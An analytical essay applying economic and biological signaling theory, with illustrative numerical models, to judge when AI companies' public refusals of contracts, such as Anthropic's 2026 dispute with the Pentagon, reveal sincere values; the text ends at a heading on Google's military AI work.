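# When an AI Company's Public Refusal Is Credible Evidence of Its Values

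## What a refusal can tell an outsider

A *refusal* is a publicly known decision by an artificial intelligence (AI) company to turn down revenue, investment or a customer for a stated ethical reason. For such reasons, AI companies have declined military work, shut out certain customers, kept finished models off the market and promised to carry no advertising. A refusal need not end the relationship. When Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, it wrote that it would still prefer to serve the department with two safeguards in place.

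Refusals are hard to interpret because they can benefit the company that makes them. Anthropic had a $200 million contract at stake in its dispute with the Pentagon, according to the Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026). But by early March, the company's reputation had risen and Claude had passed ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026).

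A company's refusal is not evidence either way about its values if a company without those values would also have refused. PRNEWS's *Anthropic Walked the Walk*, a commentary in the public-relations trade press, says Anthropic's refusal "shows a company defending its values". A sceptic could look at the download figures and conclude that Anthropic refused for the publicity. Neither conclusion takes into account what a company without those principles would have done in Anthropic's place.

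A company's *values* are the things it would give up money or power for, even if nobody rewarded it for doing so. This definition excludes a policy of turning away gambling firms because other clients like it. Such a policy may be a good one, but the company would probably drop it if those clients' tastes changed. The definition also makes values hard to observe, because a public refusal always has an audience that may reward the company.

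Whether a refusal was right is a separate question from whether it reflects the company's values. A company can do the right thing for publicity or sincerely act on a mistaken principle.

### Why outsiders look at acts

Outsiders cannot see a company's motives, so they have to infer them from what it visibly does. A *signal* is an observable act or feature that the sender controls and that others can use to learn about something they cannot see. *Cheap talk* is a statement that is no harder to make when it is false than when it is true. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication".

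Cheap talk is sometimes informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm that wants to give an applicant, Sally, a demanding job if she is able and an easier one if she is not. If a less able Sally would find the demanding job too stressful, so that she gets a payoff of 0 from it and 1 from the easier job, she has no reason to lie and the firm can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and performance is hard to monitor, so that a less able Sally gets 2 from it instead of 0, Sally will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the firm learns nothing by asking.

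AI companies that talk about their ethics are mostly in Sally's second position. Principled and unprincipled companies both want customers, recruits and regulators to think they are principled. Companies can also attach good motives to ordinary commercial deals. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the host described an OpenAI press release that presented a data-centre deal in the United Arab Emirates as a win for democracy. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board in 2023, replied that it "certainly looks cynical". Toner could not see the motive either. But OpenAI had reason to publish much the same press release whether or not it cared about democracy, so the text is weak evidence of its motive.

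Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, considers two developers that make identical ethical commitments, one honestly and the other because customers and regulators want to hear them. Rosenstock's short answer to whether an observer can tell them apart is "we can't", since nobody can detect an intention.

Checking promises against conduct helps up to a point. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on pledges they had made to the American government. One pledge was merely to commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The scoring criteria make this something an outsider can look for by specifying that the company must empower a trust and safety team that it explicitly mentions. A good score is evidence that a company does what it promised, but much weaker evidence that it would keep doing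 so if that required a serious sacrifice.

A refusal gives an outsider two kinds of evidence, the lost revenue and the stated ethical reason. The lost revenue is a real cost if the deal was real and worth having. The ethical reason is weak evidence on its own, because the company could give the same reason for dropping a deal it disliked on other grounds.

### Rival explanations

At least seven explanations can fit a refusal:

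- The people who decided believed the deal was wrong, and would have turned it down in private too.
- The company expected customers to reward it by more than the deal was worth.
- Staff objected. Skilled AI researchers can leave for a competitor, so managers may give up a contract to keep them, whatever the managers themselves think of it.
- The company wanted to please a government. Turning away a foreign customer, for example, might win favour or contracts at home.
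- The company wanted to harm a rival, by making any competitor that took the same money look bad.
- It could not deliver. The Philadelphia Inquirer's report on the Pentagon dispute mentions a growing suspicion that chatbots are not capable enough for acts of war, and a supplier that privately shared the suspicion would have a reason to stay out that had nothing to do with ethics.
- The deal was worth little anyway, perhaps because other customers would pay more for the same computing power.

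Several of these can be true at once, and usually some are. *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) traces good deeds to a mixture of altruism, material incentives and concern for one's image, and the evidence it collects suggests that image matters a lot. Anonymous gifts typically make up at most 1% of donations. In an Italian scheme, medals for frequent blood donors had a significant effect only when newspapers published the results.

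Their most useful example for judging refusals comes from volunteer firefighters in Vermont. Researchers measured each volunteer's altruism by how much the volunteer would share in a laboratory game, then compared it with time spent on different duties. Altruism made a difference to attendance at training, which few people see, but not to turnout for emergency calls, which are far more visible. Volunteers whose car licence plates advertised their role showed the reverse pattern.

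This finding is about individuals and may not apply to companies. If it does, it weakens public refusals as evidence of values, because they are visible acts, and visible acts were the ones that failed to identify the altruists. Bénabou and Tirole also argue that the more publicity a good deed attracts, the more observers attribute it to image-seeking, which partly offsets the gain to the doer's reputation.

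A company's leaders can sincerely believe that a contract is wrong and also be glad that customers agree with them. The refusal reflects the company's values if that belief would have been enough for them to refuse without the customers' approval. The approval makes this harder to establish, but it does not show that the belief would have been insufficient.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a way to weigh these explanations together. It helps to simplify to two kinds of company. A *sincere company* would bear a cost of its own if it broke the principle; its leaders might find the work repugnant, say, and need a great deal of money to overcome that. A *profit-seeking company* follows the principle only when that pays. The rule is then:

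$$\frac{P(\text{sincere}\mid\text{refusal})}{P(\text{profit-seeking}\mid\text{refusal})}=\frac{P(\text{sincere})}{P(\text{profit-seeking})}\times\frac{P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{sincere})}{P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{profit-seeking})}$$

The left side is the odds that the company is sincere after the observer learns of the refusal. The first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as likely a sincere company is to make this refusal as a profit-seeking one.

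Suppose an observer initially considers a company equally likely to be sincere or profit-seeking. If 60% of sincere companies and 20% of profit-seeking companies would refuse a certain contract, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a refusal raises the probability that the company is sincere from 50% to 75%. If 60% of both kinds would refuse, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%, however large the contract is and however well the company explains its refusal.

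Each self-interested explanation that fits the case makes it more likely that a profit-seeking company would have refused, which raises the denominator of that last fraction and lowers the likelihood ratio. A critic who points out that a refusal was good for business therefore gives a reason to lower the ratio. The size of the reduction should depend on how much business the company had reason to expect when it decided, which may differ a lot from what it later got. Someone who finds the critic only half convincing might lower the ratio from 3 to 2, which takes their estimate from 75% to about 67%.

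The percentages in this example are invented. Nobody has a large sample of comparable refusals by real companies, so any ratio has to come from an argument about incentives.

### Where the ideas come from

That style of argument began with job markets. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what an employer who cannot observe ability before hiring might learn from an applicant's education. He showed that education distinguishes applicants only if the able ones need less money, time and effort overall to get it. If everyone needs the same amount, applicants facing the same wages make the same choice and the employer learns nothing. Spence described the employer's learning as a move from prior to posterior probabilities, as in the example above. He also remarked that an applicant "need not think of himself as signaling". Likewise, a company's leaders may refuse a contract without thinking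 about the audience, and the audience can still learn from the refusal.

Two years later, the biologist Zahavi proposed a related idea about animals. *Mate Selection* (Zahavi, 1975) argued that the peacock's tail attracts females because it is a handicap. Bright plumes make the male conspicuous to predators and long ones make escape harder, so only the best males can sustain them and weak males cannot bluff. Many biologists came to believe that signals are honest because they are costly. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) rejects this, and argues that signals are honest when cheating is costly and that an honest sender may bear no net cost.

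The correction matters for refusals because people tend to quote the size of the lost contract as if it measured sincerity. A *costly signal*, in the sense useful to an observer, is an act that would not be worthwhile for someone who lacks the trait it is meant to show. A very expensive refusal can fail that test if the company expects to gain more from refusing than it loses.

Rosenstock was among the first to apply signaling theory to AI developers, building partly on 2019 work by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield about cooperation between developers. Rosenstock's term "beneficence signaling" covers all the ways developers can convey that their technology and how they build it are good for society. These include visible refusals, and companies can't choose which of their acts outsiders will read as signals. Since intentions are undetectable, Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are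 hard to fake. A gazelle's high leap in front of a predator is hard to fake because it requires agility, whereas harmless frogs can and do copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. Rosenstock also warns that rewarding a signal can make it less reliable. If customers start to favour companies that refuse military money, companies with no objection to that money will have a reason to refuse it too.

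In October 2023 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to governments and to companies that release language models. It used a somewhat different definition, in which a signal is costly if backing down later would hurt the sender. Many refusals also meet this definition, because a company that later took the money would look bad.

Shortly before the American election of November 2024, the policy researcher Miles Brundage set a broader goal in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. He wanted developers to be able to demonstrate that they pose no significant danger to third parties. He thinks outsiders should be confident that a developer will not cause or enable a catastrophe by accident, that its statements about risks and about the uses of its technology are complete and accurate, and that it is not planning deliberate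 harm. A refusal bears mostly on the last of these. A company might sincerely reject weapons work and still have security so poor that someone steals its models. Brundage thinks all this is hard to demonstrate because AI has so many uses and the necessary evidence may expose trade secrets or private data. He proposes outside auditors and payments to whistleblowers, both of which would produce evidence that the company had not selected for publication.

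### Whose values

A company that refuses is made up of people who may disagree. Rosenstock notes that a set of ethical principles can be an honest statement by the people who wrote it and still be useless for predicting how the company will act. The same could be true of a founder's heartfelt explanation of a refusal, if the founder can be outvoted.

Bénabou and Tirole distinguish three meanings of corporate social responsibility, and whose values a refusal reveals depends on which one applies. The company may be taking a longer view of its profits, in which case the refusal shows patience. It may be acting for customers, investors or employees who want it to behave well and will accept some cost for that. The values are then theirs, and the company will probably keep to the principle for as long as they insist. Or insiders such as founders and directors may be spending the company's money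 on their own convictions. This is closest to what admirers of a refusal usually have in mind, but the commitment lasts only while those insiders remain in charge and keep their convictions.

An outsider who wants to predict the next decision needs to know the organisation's values, meaning what it would give up under whoever controls it. A founder's convictions matter to the extent that the founder can act on them over the objections of investors and the board, and those of staff matter to the extent that staff can threaten to leave.

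Control of a company can change after it refuses something, which may make the refusal less credible as a signal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses this problem for states, as part of examining whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Standard signaling models assume that the sender's hidden characteristics stay fixed. In practice, decision-makers and their aims change, so a signal that would be credible from a fixed sender may not be credible from a real one. The problem is arguably worse for companies, since a new chief executive or a large new investor can arrive within months.

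Patell and Guest argue that how a state behaves while others constrain it may be a poor guide to how it would behave if AI gave it an overwhelming advantage, and that sums of money that look large today could look trivial by then. For the same reason, when an AI company refuses a contract while it still has strong competitors, the refusal is only weak evidence of what the company would do without them.

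## When turning down money separates sincere companies from the rest

### Spence's job market

The main example in Spence's paper has two groups of workers. A less able worker is worth 1 to an employer and an able worker is worth 2. The employer can't tell which is which, but can see how much education each applicant has. Education adds nothing to productivity in this example, and an amount y of it costs a less able worker y and an able worker y/2.

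Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level y\* and 1 to everyone else. Only reaching y\* raises pay, so each worker chooses either no education or exactly y\*. A less able worker who studies ends up with 2 − y\*, which is worse than 1 if y\* is above 1. An able worker who studies ends up with 2 − y\*/2, which is better than 1 if y\* is below 2. So if y\* is 1.5, only the able workers study. New hires then perform as the employer expected, so the employer has no reason to change the rule. Economists call this *separation*, meaning that the two kinds of worker act differently and can be told apart by what they do.

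In *pooling*, sincere and insincere companies act alike, so an observer can't tell them apart by what they do. Spence showed that pooling can happen even when everyone pays for the signal. Suppose half the workers are able, and the employer pays 1.5, the average worker's value, to anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. A less able worker who studies keeps 1.1 after the cost of studying, which is more than 1, so everyone studies and the employer doesn't learn who is able. The requirement persists because a worker who ignored it would lose pay. Some public commitments to AI ethics may work like this, if customers expect them from every company and every company makes them.

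In the model, any y\* between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly, so a stricter requirement within that range wastes effort without improving the information. The signal must also be hard enough to deter the less able but not so hard that it deters the able. If education came only in blocks of one unit or three, the less able could complete one unit without losing out, and three would take more effort than the gain was worth to the able. Students can usually choose how long to study, but a company has to respond to whatever offer arrives, and the offer may be too small or too large for an observer to learn anything from the response.

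### A model of refusal

Studying is harder for some workers than for others, but both kinds of company lose the same contract when they refuse it. The companies differ in how much they would lose by accepting it. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate when that difference becomes visible.

A company receives an offer that would require it to break an ethical principle. Three amounts matter, all in millions of dollars:

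- *C* is what refusing costs the company in lost revenue and penalties.
- *m* is what breaking the principle would cost a sincere company. For a profit-seeking company it is zero.
- *r* is what the company would gain, in customers, recruits and goodwill, if observers became certain that it was sincere.

If observers think a company that refuses has a probability *b* of being sincere, the company earns *rb* for refusing. Accepting earns no such reward. A profit-seeking company therefore gets *C* by accepting, and a sincere company gets *C* − *m*. Either gets *rb* by refusing. So:

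$$\text{a profit-seeking company refuses if } rb > C$$

$$\text{a sincere company refuses if } rb + m > C$$

A sincere company needs a reward that is *m* smaller than an insincere one does. This difference plays the same role as able workers' lower education costs. In the cases below, *m* is 200, and observers initially believe there is a 30% chance that the company is sincere.

When *C* = 300 and *r* = 200, a profit-seeking company would earn 300 by accepting and at most 200 by refusing, even if everyone believed it was sincere, so it accepts. If observers believe a sincere company, it gets 200 by refusing and 300 − 200 = 100 by accepting, so it refuses. Only sincere companies refuse, so a refusal raises observers' belief that the company is sincere from 30% to 100%.

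Suppose *r* rises to 400 while the contract is still worth 300. If observers took every refusal as proof of sincerity, every profit-seeking company would refuse, giving up 300 to gain 400. But then a refusal would leave belief at 30%, and the reward would be only 120, which isn't worth 300. The outcome lies between these extremes, where a profit-seeking company does equally well by refusing or accepting. That requires *rb* = *C*, so belief after a refusal is *C*/*r*, or 75%.

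Refusals deserve that much belief only if profit-seeking companies refuse one time in seven. Out of 100 companies, all 30 sincere ones and 10 of the 70 profit-seeking ones then refuse, so 30 of the 40 refusals are sincere. The likelihood ratio is 7. One profit-seeking company in seven might refuse because slightly different circumstances make a good reputation worth a little more to it, so no company has to choose at random.

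After a refusal, observers put the chance that the company is sincere at 75%, whatever lower figure they started with. If they had started at 10%, profit-seeking companies would refuse one time in 27, and belief after a refusal would again be 75%. If belief after a refusal were above 75%, more profit-seeking companies would refuse until it fell back.

Biologists call such partly honest outcomes hybrid equilibria. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) used computer simulations to compare them with fully honest signals that rely on a large fitness penalty for signaling. Where both were possible, simulated evolution was far more likely to produce the partly honest kind. This result comes from one biological model, but it gives some reason to expect that refusals will usually be imperfect evidence.

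With *C* = 100 and *r* = 400, refusing is worth 120 even if observers' belief stays at its initial 30%. A profit-seeking company therefore gains a net 20 by refusing. Both kinds of company refuse, so observers learn nothing about a company's values from seeing it turn down $100 million.

Finally, suppose *C* is larger than *r* + *m*, as when the contract is worth 500 and *r* and *m* are both 200. Even if everyone would believe its refusal, a sincere company gets 200 by refusing and 300 by accepting, after subtracting 200 for breaking its principle. Sincere and profit-seeking companies both accept, and belief again stays at 30%. So accepting the money does not prove that a company has bad values. The sincere company here would have given up $200 million for its principle, but refusing meant giving up more.

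| *C* | *r* | Who refuses | Belief after a refusal | Belief after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | Sincere companies only | 100% | 0% |
| 300 | 400 | All sincere companies and one in seven profit-seeking ones | 75% | 0% |
| 100 | 400 | Both kinds | 30% | Nobody accepts |
| 500 | 200 | Neither kind | Nobody refuses | 30% |

The same $300 million refusal is conclusive evidence of sincerity when the reward is $200 million and fairly strong evidence when it is $400 million. If the reward were above $1 billion, the refusal would be no evidence, because even a 30% belief that the company is sincere would be worth more than the contract.

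### What a refusal establishes

Real sincere companies would differ in *m*. Observers who know *C* and *r* can infer from a refusal that the company's *m* is larger than *C* − *rb*, the part of the price that the reward does not cover. If the contract is 300, the reward is 200 and the belief is 100%, they learn that the company would give up at least $100 million for the principle. If the reward is 400 and the belief is 75%, the reward covers the whole price and the minimum is zero.

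This also means separation does not show that a company would have refused in private. In the case with *C* = 300 and *r* = 200, the sincere company's *m* is 200, so it would have accepted without an audience. Its values are real, and profit-seeking companies lack them, but at that price they were not enough without the reward for refusing publicly. Only a company whose *m* is larger than *C* would refuse without any reward.

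The same case could also end with every company accepting the money. Suppose observers would keep their belief at 30% after seeing a refusal. A sincere company would then get 60 by refusing and 100 by accepting, so it would accept. Since nobody would refuse, observers would never see anything to correct their view. *Costly Signalling* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture notes on Spence's model, calls the same outcome in education a self-fulfilling prophecy.

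Dean's remedy is the *intuitive criterion*, which the economists Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987. Observers who see an unexpected act should ask who could possibly have gained from it. A sincere company could gain by giving up 300 for a reward of at most 200, but a profit-seeking company could not. So observers should conclude that a company that refuses is sincere, and once they reason this way, the sincere company will refuse.

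The criterion helps less when the reward is 400, because a profit-seeking company could then gain from refusing if observers believed it was sincere. If the public would put the chance of sincerity below 25% after any refusal, neither kind of company would refuse. Cynicism about corporate motives can therefore remove some of the evidence that would show whether it is justified.

The model also simplifies by assuming two kinds of company, one decision and observers who know the stakes. Spence said his own model was about people who are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling. AI companies are few and repeatedly decide whether to turn down money. A reputation that lasts for years increases *r*, which makes imitation more attractive, but repeated decisions also give observers more to compare.

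### How rewards blur the evidence

In the model, raising *r* from 200 to 400 was enough to make a conclusive refusal doubtful. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) gives a more general theory of how rewards spoil the reputational value of good deeds. In that paper's model, people differ in how much they care about a cause and about money, and in the fuller version, also about their image. Someone who sees a good deed learns only that these motives together outweighed the sacrifice.

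Bénabou and Tirole calculate how much credit altruism should get. In the simplest version, altruism and the taste for money are unrelated and everyone cares equally about image. If a person contributes more than observers expected, the share of the surprise that they should attribute to altruism is

$$\frac{1}{1+y^2\sigma_y^2/\sigma_a^2}$$

Here *y* is the reward per unit of good deed, σ<sub>a</sub> is how widely people vary in altruism, and σ<sub>y</sub> is how widely they vary in their taste for money. With no reward, altruism gets all the credit. When *y*σ<sub>y</sub> equals σ<sub>a</sub>, altruism gets half, and if the reward then doubles, it gets a fifth.

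The problem arises when a reward matters more to some than to others and observers cannot tell how much it matters to each. If everyone wanted money equally, σ<sub>y</sub> would be zero and observers could allow for the reward, however large. But a favourable headline, for example, may be worth far more to an AI company that is about to raise money or is struggling to hire than to one that is doing neither. Outsiders could allow for this if they knew exactly how much each company stood to gain. They usually have only a rough idea, which matters more when the possible gain is larger.

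Mellström and Johannesson's experiment on blood donation fits this account. Among women, 52% were willing to join a donor programme for nothing, but only 30% when offered about $7. When they could pass the payment to a cancer charity, 53% were willing. Among men, 28% were willing to join for nothing, and the offers did not change this significantly. Bénabou and Tirole, who cite the experiment, explain the result by saying that the women cared more than the men about being seen, or seeing themselves, as caring people, and that payment made donating a weaker sign of that. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

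Bénabou and Tirole also calculate how much the suspicion of image-seeking offsets the benefit of publicity. In one version of their model, once visibility is already high, the total reputational incentive grows only with the cube root of visibility, so eight times the publicity would only double the incentive. This puts some limit on *r* for an AI company, though the cube root depends on the particular mathematical form they chose.

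Bénabou and Tirole show why giving up a reward, as the women in the experiment did, can fail to restore a company's credibility. Suppose some people care enormously about their image and the rest don't care at all. Those who don't care have no reason to hand back a reward, so handing it back reveals a concern with image. Image-seekers therefore do better by keeping the money and blending in, and nobody hands it back.

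That result is about payment for a good deed. It does not undermine refusals in general, because an AI company that turns down payment for something it considers wrong has a reason besides image, namely *m*. The argument does apply to showy additions, such as refusing a contract and then announcing that any resulting profits will be donated. A company that does this probably shows more about its interest in observers' opinion than about its principles.

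Bénabou and Tirole also count the shame of failing to do a good deed, which the refusal model leaves out. In the earlier example, the contract was for 300 and the reward was 200. If either kind of company would also lose goodwill worth 150 by accepting, the contract would be worth only 150 to a profit-seeking company, and some profit-seeking companies would refuse it. Belief that a refusing company is sincere would then fall from 100% to 75%. If refusing a kind of work becomes normal for AI companies, each refusal will be weaker evidence, even if the norm does a lot of good.

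### The cost to an imitator

In the model, a refusal is credible because of what it would cost an imitator, not what it costs the sincere company. Biologists disagreed for decades about the equivalent point in their field.

Zahavi's handicap principle, which he introduced using the example of the peacock's tail, held that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". Many biologists were sceptical until 1990, when Grafen published a mathematical model in which displays honestly revealed males' quality. In the model, each increase in display harmed a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. Grafen thought this vindicated Zahavi. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* quotes Grafen's conclusion that a trait which signals quality "must be a handicap".

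Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that animals can signal honestly without losing anything by it. In their simplest example, an animal loses nothing by advertising any quality up to its true one but dies if it exaggerates, so every animal tells the truth and none suffers a loss. The penalty need not be death. Honest animals can lose almost nothing by signalling as long as the loss rises steeply enough just beyond the honest level. Lachmann and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure what an animal would lose by departing from honesty, rather than what honest animals lose.

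Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, went further and argued that Grafen's model had never supported Zahavi's theory. Zahavi held that waste makes a signal reliable, whereas males in Grafen's model invest efficiently, and the signal is honest because the same display is a worse trade-off for a weak male. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved for a broad class of models that an honest signal can have any cost, including a negative one, which means that sending it benefits the sender however others respond.

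Honest signals can still harm the sender. Lachmann and colleagues accept that a baby bird's begging can attract predators whether or not the bird is hungry, so even honest begging can be dangerous. The dispute was over whether the harm makes signals honest, and on that point the critics seem clearly right.

A signal can also have a negative cost in the refusal model. Suppose *C* is 300, *r* is 200 and a sincere company's *m* is 350. Accepting would leave the sincere company 50 worse off than if it had received no offer, so it would gladly refuse even without a reward. A profit-seeking company would still accept, so the refusal is conclusive even though the sincere company gave up nothing it wanted on balance.

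So the objection that a company "never wanted the contract anyway" could mean two things. If no company would have wanted the contract, *C* was small and a profit-seeking company would have refused too. If only this company didn't want it, and the reason was the principle, then the company does hold that principle, which is what observers were trying to find out.

The relevant cost is also the one the company had reason to expect when it decided. Suppose refusing carries a 10% risk of a $3 billion penalty and no other cost, so the expected cost is $300 million. Afterwards, the refusal will look free if the penalty never came and heroic if it did. The company made the same decision in both cases, so observers should draw the same conclusion about its values, provided they agree on what the risk was.

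The same goes for the reward, so the evidence is no weaker or stronger if the reward turns out larger or smaller than the company expected. The outcome is useful only as a clue to what the company could have foreseen, and it is easy to overrate because outcomes tend to look obvious in hindsight.

Lachmann and colleagues also explain why some signals have to be hard to produce and others don't. A peahen cannot check a male's genes when she chooses him, so his tail has to be hard to produce. A male sparrow's black bib indicates how well he fights and is very easy to grow, but other sparrows can test it by starting a fight, and they punish birds that fight worse than their bibs indicate. Lachmann and colleagues predict that easily produced signals will work where the signaler and receiver share interests or where the receiver can check the claim.

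A refusal contains claims of both types. Journalists, courts or the customer can often establish whether there was a contract and whether the company turned it down, so a company that invents a refusal runs a serious risk of exposure. Nobody can check in the same way whether the company would keep to its principle if offered more money. To judge that, observers, like the peahen, need to see an act that would not have been worthwhile for an imitator.

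### Four kinds of cost

How much an insincere company loses by imitating a sincere one depends partly on when it pays and whether it can get the money back. CSET's report *Decoding Intentions*, whose examples include Anthropic's delayed release of Claude, distinguishes four ways a signal can be costly. It was written for policymakers trying to judge the intentions of governments and companies, and most of its examples are broader than refusals.

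*Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break. CSET's examples include policy statements and public promises to test AI models. A company loses almost nothing when it promises never to do a certain kind of work. If it is sincere, it also expects to lose little later, but a company that plans to break the promise has to expect a penalty. This works the same way as the sparrow's arrangement, and it also fails when nobody checks or nobody punishes. It can also hurt an honest company if the public wrongly concludes that it broke its promise.

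*Sunk costs* are costs the sender accepts from the start, such as the price of building large facilities for testing AI. When a company refuses a contract and permanently loses it to a competitor, the lost revenue is a sunk cost. Sincere and insincere companies both lose this revenue, so the loss separates them only if it exceeds the reward.

*Installment costs* come due over time. CSET's examples include tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres and continuing verification of AI systems. Many refusals carry costs of this type, because the customer will probably ask again. Suppose a contract is worth $100 million a year for three years, and refusing it brings a reward of up to $200 million within months. A company that refuses for all three years gives up $300 million. But a profit-seeking company could refuse now, collect the reward and take the work next year, when attention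 has moved on. That would cost it only $100 million, so after the initial refusal observers would be 50% confident that the company is sincere, instead of 100%. Continued refusal after the publicity has faded is then better evidence than the announcement was.

*Reducible costs* are costs that the sender pays up front but can offset later. CSET's examples include investment in AI models whose workings are easier to interpret, which may eventually pay for itself. Similarly, a company that refuses a contract might sell another customer the computing power the contract would have used. If that recovers $250 million of a $300 million contract, the refusal really costs $50 million, though newspapers would still report a $300 million sacrifice. If the reward for being fully believed sincere is $200 million, observers' initial belief of 30% is worth $60 million to the company. That is more than the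 refusal costs, so both sincere and insincere companies refuse, and observers learn nothing.

CSET warns that commercial companies may think about these costs differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional. Both points make it harder for an outsider to estimate the cost of a refusal. The contract's headline value is still a poor substitute for that estimate, because it ignores resale, reversal and reward.

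### Quiet refusals

If the reward is what makes refusals easy to imitate, a company could make its refusal more credible by not publicising it, but then fewer people would find out. Hoffman, Hilbe and Nowak (2018), in *The signal-burying game can explain why we obscure positive traits and good deeds*, studied when such modesty is advantageous. They wanted to explain puzzles such as large anonymous donations, which people admire more than public ones even though the donor seems to give up the gain in reputation.

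In their game, a sender has high, medium or low quality. Low-quality senders cannot send a signal. The others can send one openly or bury it. Receivers notice a buried signal only some of the time, but those who do can tell that the sender buried it. Some receivers want only high-quality partners, while the rest will accept anyone of medium quality or better. Under certain conditions, medium-quality senders signal openly and high-quality senders bury their signals.

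For example, suppose half the receivers are choosy, half are ordinary, and receivers notice a buried signal 40% of the time. A high-quality sender values a choosy partner at 5 and an ordinary one at 1, while a medium-quality sender values both at 1. If the high-quality sender advertises the signal, choosy receivers mistake it for a medium-quality sender and reject it, so it gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it buries the signal, it gets 0.4 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.2. The medium-quality sender would get 0.4 by burying the signal and 0.5 by advertising it. The high-quality sender therefore buries the signal and the medium-quality sender advertises it, provided that sending it reduces the payoff by no more than 1.2 for the high-quality sender and 0.5 for the medium-quality sender.

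A buried signal conveys that the sender does not much need the people who might miss it, or that it expects the truth to come out anyway. For an AI company, the choosy receivers might be experienced safety researchers deciding where to work, and the ordinary ones might be the general public. If a company quietly turns down a contract and a former employee reveals the refusal a year later, the company was probably not counting on the refusal to increase app downloads.

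The refusal model gives a similar result. With a contract of 300 and a reward of 400, some profit-seeking companies refuse openly. If they had to refuse quietly, with a 50% chance that anyone would learn of it, their expected reward would be at most 200, so they would all accept the contract. A sincere company would still refuse, because it would have an expected reward of 200 and would also avoid the 200 it would lose by breaking its principle. A quiet refusal that later came to light would therefore be conclusive evidence of sincerity, whereas an open refusal would leave belief in the company's sincerity at 75%.

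There are two complications. First, a company can arrange its own leak, and a refusal it always planned to reveal is just a delayed public refusal. Hoffman and colleagues also find that high-quality senders who can choose how well to hide a signal will hide it only as much as they need to. So observers should ask how likely discovery was when the company refused, and whether the company helped bring it about. Second, modesty may be customary. *Universal modesty in signal-burying games* identifies an equilibrium of the same game in which everyone who sends a signal makes it less conspicuous. If every AI company kept quiet about the contracts it declined, silence would not distinguish the sincere ones.

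Quiet refusals also make a company's silence hard to interpret. Outsiders learn only about the refusals that become public, so a company with no known refusals may have made several.

### Refusing without weighing the price

A company might also gain credibility by refusing before working out what the refusal will cost. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, asked why people trust those who help without calculating. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is, even if both do it.

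In their model, one player receives an envelope each round containing the temptation to betray a partner, which is usually small but occasionally very large. The player chooses whether to look inside, then cooperates or betrays. The partner sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship. If the partner leaves whenever the player looks, cooperating without looking is stable as long as the relationship is worth at least the *average* temptation. If the partner tolerates looking, cooperation is stable only if the relationship is worth at least the *largest* temptation, because a player who looks can cooperate until a large temptation arrives and then betray.

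Suppose the relationship is worth 10 in total, and the temptation is 2 nine times in ten and 30 the rest of the time. The average temptation is 4.8, so a player who never looks does better by cooperating. A player who looks will cooperate until a 30 turns up and then betray. The partner should therefore care whether the player looks, if a betrayal would do enough harm to outweigh the benefits of the good rounds. Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations that learn from experience, and cooperation without looking emerged without anyone reasoning it out. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) gives a version for encounters that happen only once.

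If an AI company turns down several modest contracts after careful study, observers learn little about whether it would refuse a much larger one, such as a deal on which its survival depends. A company that rejects a whole category of work, without asking what each customer would pay, gives better evidence that a high price won't change its answer. That policy wouldn't appeal to a profit-seeking company, which would need to compare *C* with *rb* each time to know whether refusing was worthwhile.

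Hoffman and colleagues apply the idea to politicians. Voters distrust a candidate who adopts a position once it becomes popular, because the candidate may drop it when it stops being popular. But voters want politicians to think hard about how a war would affect other people. In the model, people lose trust by calculating the costs and benefits to themselves. By the same reasoning, an AI company loses some credibility if it finds out how much a military contract is worth before refusing it, but not if it carefully studies whether the system would harm civilians.

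The argument depends on the model's assumption that observers can tell whether someone looked. In person, hesitation or an awkward question can reveal it. But a company can do its calculations in a private meeting and then announce that the money was never a consideration. Its directors may also feel obliged to know the value of any large contract before they reject it.

Outsiders can sometimes compare the dates of the rule and the offer instead. If a company published a specific rule before the customer made an offer, and then followed it, the company at least committed itself without knowing exactly how much money it would give up. A principle that first appears in the announcement of the refusal doesn't show this, because the company may have chosen it after calculating what refusing would cost. Even an early rule is only partial evidence, since a company can adopt one when it expects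 the forbidden work to be worth little and rewrite it when a better offer comes.

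## Google and military AI: a refusal made under staff pressure, later withdrawn

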